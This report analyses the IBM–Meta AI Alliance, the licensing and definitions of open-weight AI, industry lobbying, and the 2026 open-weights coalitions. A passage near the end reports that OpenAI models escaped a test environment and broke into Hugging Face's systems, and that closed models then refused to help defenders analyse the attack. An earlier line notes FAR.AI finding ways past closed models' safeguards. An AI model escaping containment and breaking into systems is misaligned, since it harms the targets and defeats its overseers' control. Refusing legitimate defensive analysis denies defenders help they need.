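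*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conclusions, even though some of its authors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. It adds that people who retrain a model for ordinary purposes can accidentally weaken its safeguards. But outsiders need the weights for some research into how models work internally, and running and retraining the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that the danger comes mainly from well-funded groups. The paper leaves loss of human control out of its list of risks because its authors found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk.

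Closed models have safety problems too, though their owners can at least patch them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the nonprofit FAR.AI had found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Whether the benefits of open release outweigh the dangers depends on what the model can do, and models have become more capable since the launch. In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported a British government institute's finding that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The safety case for releasing Llama 2 was decent, but it doesn't automatically carry over to a model that can find and exploit security holes.

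### Two definitions

OSI finished its own definition first, publishing version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in late 2024 after two years of work, according to InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024). The definition extends the freedoms to use, study, modify and share from software to AI systems. One of its stated aims, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, was to combat "openwashing", or calling a system open source when its licence contains restrictions that open source does not allow.

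Mozilla (2024) observed that a system either meets the definition or doesn't, which is the opposite of what Raghavan had proposed. Some critics quoted in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* called the definition too lenient because it lets developers describe their training data in detail when they cannot share it. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* called it too conservative about licences that forbid harmful uses, which many freely shared models have. Partnership on AI recommends such a licence for some open releases, so a model released under its safety advice may not qualify as open source.

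In *Defining Open Source AI*, the Alliance offered a "working definition" under which a developer should publish a model's weights, the code to run it and some documentation, all under a permissive licence. It treated training data and training code as welcome extras and classed them as open science. It named the Llama family as an example. The Alliance also argued that a "monolithic definition" threatened to block progress, and that regulators who adopted too narrow a definition could leave cutting-edge AI to a few large companies.

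This is a fair point, since the definition of open-source software also took years to mature. But the statement sets a baseline without defining levels, so it does not provide the scale that Raghavan described. Llama also does not appear to meet the baseline, since a licence that lets Meta turn away its largest competitors and prohibits a long list of uses is not permissive in the ordinary sense. Lazzaro's suspicion had little support in December 2023, but this document makes it much more plausible. OSI made the same accusation in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, writing that Meta was trying to redefine open source "for their own benefit".

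### Meta's releases from 2024 to 2026

Meta kept publishing model weights after the launch, under most of the same conditions. It released Llama 3 in April 2024 under a similar licence, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* kept the threshold of 700 million users and the policy on prohibited uses, but dropped the ban on using Llama to improve other language models, which was the condition most at odds with the Alliance's aims.

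Meta faced new accusations of openwashing when it sponsored a Linux Foundation study on the benefits of open-source AI, according to ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*. The study found that organisations using closed models could expect to spend about three and a half times as much on software.

On 10 August 2026 Meta returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that it came with a "permissive" open-source licence. If that description is accurate, the licence resolves OSI's main complaint about Llama 2, though a licence alone does not show what data a company used to train its model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2,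 which a company can provide through a closed service.

In an essay published with the release, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI. He also defended distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and wrote that it was important to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 had prohibited other developers from distilling that model.

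## How the press and analysts received the launch

The AI Alliance's founding announcement doesn't mention OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor. It comes closest in two of its quotations from members. CJ Desai of ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, wrote that there was "no room for a winner-take-all approach". Rohan Malhotra of Roadzen, an insurance technology company, contrasted the Alliance with "the idea of AI being tightly controlled by a few entities".

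Most reporters described a contest. Weiss called the launch an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google "and recently Amazon". The South China Morning Post expected a "clash with OpenAI and Google", and Axios wrote that the Alliance was "firing shots" at the makers of closed models. Bloomberg's *Meta, IBM Create Industrywide AI Alliance to Share Technology* (2023) gave the calmest account, presenting the Alliance as an industry group for open-source work and noting only at the end that OpenAI wasn't a participant. AIwire's *The IBM-Meta AI Alliance Promotes Safe and Open AI Progress* (2023) was friendlier. It said that technical alliances often come and go with the economy, but that this one "seems a bit different" because so many large organisations had joined.

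IBM had encouraged reporters to see the launch as a contest. Gil gave interviews beforehand, and his "You know who" invited them to fill in the names. He also told O'Brien that open technology was not "locked in a barrel", and his colleague Chris Padilla criticised Microsoft by name. Meta was more careful, at least in Nick Clegg's statements, in which he welcomed collaboration with developers of closed models. Combining a neutral announcement with pointed interviews suited IBM, because universities and federal agencies could put their names to the announcement while newspapers still had a conflict to report.

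### The companies that stayed away

Commentators most often noted the absence of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic. Andy Thurai, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance* (2023), gave a much longer list that included Databricks, Snowflake, Cohere and Scale AI. *Champion for Openness* added Apple, which had released some of its work under open-source licences, and the makers of GPT-Neo and Mistral.

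The absence of the GPT-Neo and Mistral developers is the hardest to attribute to a dislike of openness, because they released those models under permissive licences. According to the AI Alliance, EleutherAI, which made GPT-Neo, took part in the Alliance's safety working group within a year.

ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* suggested that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out because they already had the Frontier Model Forum. That doesn't explain why Amazon and Nvidia stayed out, since neither had founded the Forum. Companies also often belong to several such bodies. IT Business found it intriguing that Partnership on AI had joined the Alliance, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft had helped found Partnership on AI in 2016.

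Fierce Network's *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance poised to square up* quoted Pierre Ferragu and colleagues at New Street Research, an investment research firm, who thought the growing dominance of Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and possibly Google worried many other companies. They wrote that an alliance "against leaders" tries to establish common standards so that the leaders can't build ecosystems that are too closed. Ritu Jyoti of IDC, a market research company, said members wanted to offer customers alternatives to the dominant products, including chips from other suppliers and AI that runs on a customer's own computers.

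Nvidia, which sold most of the chips that developers used to train AI, did not join the Alliance. One of the Alliance's six objectives was to improve the software for competing chips, including those made by its members AMD, Intel and Cerebras. Nvidia had little reason to help with that, even if it supported open models.

Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, was more suspicious of Meta. He told TechTarget, in *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance to promote open AI*, that "the cynical way to look at this" was that Meta had missed its chance to lead in AI and was now getting others to sign up with it. He couldn't see what Google, Microsoft or Amazon would gain from a group "heavily run by Meta".

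Shah was probably right that the absent companies had little to gain, but he seems to have picked the wrong founder. IBM proposed the alliance to Meta, and an IBM executive ran it from the start. Meta already had Llama 2, the best-known open-weight model of 2023, while IBM, Weiss observed, was rarely included in discussions of AI's leading voices, and neither were Intel, Sony or Dell. Shah also suggested that IBM and Meta could both use the Alliance to stay relevant, which fits IBM well.

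The members gave more flattering reasons. IBM's Anthony Annunziata told TechTarget that AI had to be open to benefit society and to be "safe and trusted". Jeremy Barnes of ServiceNow said joining was "all about choice and transparency", because the company's customers wanted a choice of language models. Christopher Nguyen, the head of Aitomatic, wrote in the announcement that "AI independence" was vital for industrial companies.

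Barnes and Nguyen were in effect agreeing with Jyoti. A company that builds products on other people's models wants many suppliers, so that none can dictate its prices. This is self-interested but also good for the company's customers. Annunziata's reason is much broader and harder to accept as stated, because many people already benefited from closed models.

### What the analysts predicted

Mark Beccue of Futurum Group, a technology research firm, made the most optimistic forecast. He approved of the plan for working groups, telling TechTarget that with them "you will get something done", whereas otherwise "you're just kind of staring at each other". His prediction was modest but correct, as the working groups multiplied and produced guides, catalogues and a specialised model within a year.

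Beccue was less enthusiastic about open source itself. He pointed out that it isn't always secure and lacks the support businesses get with commercial software, so he expected many of them to combine open and closed tools. The lack of support was an opportunity for IBM, which sells support.

In a post that Fierce Network quoted, Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights and Strategy wrote that the Alliance's success would depend on "speed of agreement and the investment of real R&D resources". He credited IBM with dedicating its own resources, wanted more networking and software companies to join, and thought the Alliance needed "some quick wins".

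By Moorhead's standard, the Alliance's first two years were a disappointment. Annunziata told TechTarget at the launch that the safety group was already meeting, although the Alliance later dated the group's start to February 2024. SemiKong, the semiconductor model, was perhaps the closest to a quick win, and the Alliance was citing it by the summer of 2024. But the Alliance took 18 months to form a governing board and more than a year to agree on a definition of "open". In mid-2025, the research money was still only a fundraising target.

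Thurai doubted that the Alliance would add much. He told Constellation Research that developers already had plenty of tools for measuring the performance and fairness of AI systems, and he named eight, including MLPerf, a set of speed tests from MLCommons, a founding member of the Alliance. He was "not sure what the alliance is offering at this point". This was the most accurate judgement of the launch, at least for the first year, when the Alliance's main safety product was a catalogue of existing tools. Project Tapestry, the attempt to train a shared model across countries, is the best answer to his doubts so far, but it began more than two years later.

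New Street was the most pessimistic. It compared the Alliance with Open RAN, an effort to standardise the equipment that connects mobile phones to an operator's network so that operators can mix parts from different suppliers. Both used common standards to challenge dominant suppliers. New Street described Open RAN as a coalition led by Nokia and wrote that such efforts had not paid off for the companies leading them.

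The comparison looks fairly good for the Alliance's leaders. By the end of November 2026, neither IBM nor Meta had a named director at either of the two nonprofits. aicentral reported in *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* that Meta had even released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April.

It was far too pessimistic about open models, though. Citing data from the research organisation Epoch AI, aicentral put the best open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026. The Alliance contributed little to that progress, much of which came from developers outside the founding group, including Alibaba and Zhipu AI in China.

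### Two camps, and the charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve the industry instead of the public. Padilla applied the phrase to companies that spread fear about open-source AI, and Yann LeCun accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". They thought expensive safety rules would hurt free models and small developers, while the largest companies could easily afford to comply.

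O'Brien was more even-handed, describing an open camp and a closed camp whose leaders all asked for regulation while "lobbying hard to make sure the new rules work in their favor". By his account, this criticism applies to the Alliance too. One of its founding objectives was to inform policymakers about "precision regulation", a phrase not explained in the announcement.

In its first-year review, the AI Alliance drew two main lessons for legislators. They should consider open-source models separately when they write laws for large proprietary ones, and they should not make the developer of a foundation model responsible for too many of the risks that arise when others build applications with it. Both policies would save Meta and IBM trouble, because the two companies develop foundation models. The second would leave more of the responsibility with businesses that adapt those models, including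 some Alliance members.

A reasonable argument for this is that a hospital or bank knows what it will do with an open-weight model, while the developer doesn't. But the developer's lack of control after release is also the main reason critics want more precautions beforehand, so this argument isn't enough to decide who should be responsible for the most dangerous misuse.

But capture requires real influence over the decisions as well as self-interest. Three of those decisions help to test whether the Alliance had that influence.

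#### The Commerce Department's study

In February 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, asked the public for advice on open weights. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the Alliance called for regulation based on independent research into "marginal risks", the dangers that an open model adds to what people could already do without it. The Alliance also wanted the government to weigh the risks against wider access and economic growth.

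NTIA (2024) published its recommendations on 30 July 2024. It chose to monitor the risks while preparing to act, rather than restrict the release of weights or accept or promote openness. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

The AI Alliance praised NTIA's report as "forward-thinking" and listed open models that showed the benefits, beginning with IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama. It had reason to be pleased, because the government had adopted a position close to its own, though without endorsing openness as such. But NTIA received 332 written comments, many of them presumably from other supporters of open models, so the Alliance can't easily be credited with the result.

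#### California's SB 1047

In May 2024, the Alliance publicly objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. It later called for a veto. The Alliance argued that the bill would burden open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make people more dependent on proprietary systems.

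OpenAI and Google, which make proprietary systems, opposed the bill alongside Meta, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). This suggests that the two camps did not want opposite rules. OpenAI had different reasons, however. It suggested that companies would leave California and insisted that Congress should regulate AI instead, as Fortune (2024) reported. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the threat to leave a "tired argument", since the law would apply to any company that served Californians.

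Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention open source. His objection about settings resembles the Alliance's view that risk depends on the application, but his concern about smaller models is awkward for the Alliance because small open-weight models are the easiest to download and run.

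The Alliance got the veto it wanted, though not visibly for the reasons it had given, and with help from the companies it was supposed to be fighting. That help is hard to reconcile with the founders' complaint about regulatory capture, because two of the companies that LeCun had accused of seeking costly safety rules were lobbying against a bill that would impose them while it was on the governor's desk.

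#### The European exemption

The Alliance was one day old when the final talks on the EU's AI Act began, so it can't have had much effect on the deal that negotiators reached later that week. The law did exempt developers of open models from two documentation duties. To qualify, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 53.2*, they must publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model.

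The exemption is narrow. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it doesn't apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the law's category for the most capable ones, whose developers must notify the Commission and take safety measures even if the models are open. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude models that a developer monetises, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

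A university or a small research group could benefit more than either founder. Meta's largest models might pose systemic risk, and its Llama licence restricts users in ways that conflict with the term "free and open-source". IBM's Granite models fit that term better, but IBM makes its money from services around them, so it would have to be careful about the rule on monetisation.

#### A comment addressed to a member

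In 2025 the Alliance sent the Trump administration a comment on its planned AI strategy, urging it to prioritize open models. The Alliance cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that widespread adoption of foundation models could raise US productivity growth by 1.5% a year. The estimate is weak support for openness because it covers foundation models in general, including closed ones.

The comment went to the National Science Foundation and the White House science office. The Alliance listed the NSF as a founding member, which looks like a conflict of interest, although an agency collecting public comments has to accept them from everyone. According to a footnote, the text did not necessarily reflect the views of any particular member. This was an improvement on the Alliance's 2024 submissions, which it had described as a "broad consensus" of leaders in its member organisations.

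The charge of regulatory capture against the Alliance is mostly unproven. The Alliance lobbied for rules that suited its founders, and policymakers often decided in its favour, but they had other reasons and heard from many other people. The Alliance mainly asked governments to leave developers alone. That can harm the public if the risks are serious, but it doesn't shut out competitors in the way Padilla accused Microsoft of doing.

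### Microsoft and Nvidia change sides

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published a letter urging American policymakers to support open-weight models. Fortune (2026) named Nvidia and Microsoft as its leaders. The copy Nvidia posted, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral. Six of the 25 were founding members of the AI Alliance: Dell, Hugging Face, IBM, the Linux Foundation, Meta and ServiceNow. IBM had accused Microsoft in 2023 of decades of hostility to open source, but both companies signed the letter.

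Google and OpenAI also signed over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not. By 2 August there were 235 signatories, including Amazon, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Five of the six companies whose absence had drawn so much attention in 2023 had therefore signed.

The letter was clearer than the Alliance's founding announcement. It defined open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure", and it acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them. It also put much more emphasis on the United States, promising to extend American technological leadership, though Mistral is French. The Alliance had called itself "decidedly international".

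The signatories asked the government to give researchers and start-ups computing power, avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and treat distillation as a legitimate technique unless someone used it unlawfully. The letter came while the Trump administration was deciding how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, which were improving quickly, and Willison thought it was meant to head off a ban or limits.

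Axios argued that a company's position on open weights depends largely on how it makes money. Nvidia gains from every model that needs its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control. This is persuasive about Nvidia, but Nvidia had the same interest in open models in 2023. The difference is that the Alliance, unlike the letter, aimed to help chips that compete with Nvidia's.

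OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by its revenue, but signing was a very small commitment because the letter contained no request for companies to publish anything. aicentral noted that OpenAI and Google had also released some open-weight models by then, under a more permissive licence than Llama's. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that capable open models are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release.

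On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate coalition that develops open tools for computer security. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported that IBM was a founding partner, and the launch-day list in Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* also includes Microsoft. Reporters again looked for missing companies, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* pointed to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

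This coalition could support its case with a recent attack. That month OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed models refused to help because the material looked dangerous. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no supplier can switch off. Closed developers could reduce this need by giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions, but they would have to arrange it before an attack.

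The partner list has since grown to more than a hundred names, among them several whose absence analysts noticed in 2023: Amazon, Databricks, Snowflake, Cohere, Mistral and EleutherAI. The largest companies now line up like this:

| Company | AI Alliance, December 2023 | Open-weights letter, July 2026 | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Co-founder | First signatories | Partner |
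| Meta | Co-founder | First signatories | Not listed |
| Microsoft | Absent | First signatories | Partner |
| Nvidia | Absent | First signatories | Founder |
| Amazon | Absent | Signed by 2 August | Partner |
| Google | Absent | Signed within days | Not listed |
| OpenAI | Absent | Signed within days | Not listed |
| Anthropic | Absent | Had not signed by 27 July | Not listed |

Nine of the AI Alliance's founding members, including IBM, Intel, Red Hat and Hugging Face, are on Nvidia's list of partners. The Alliance itself is not on that list or among the letter's first 25 signatories.
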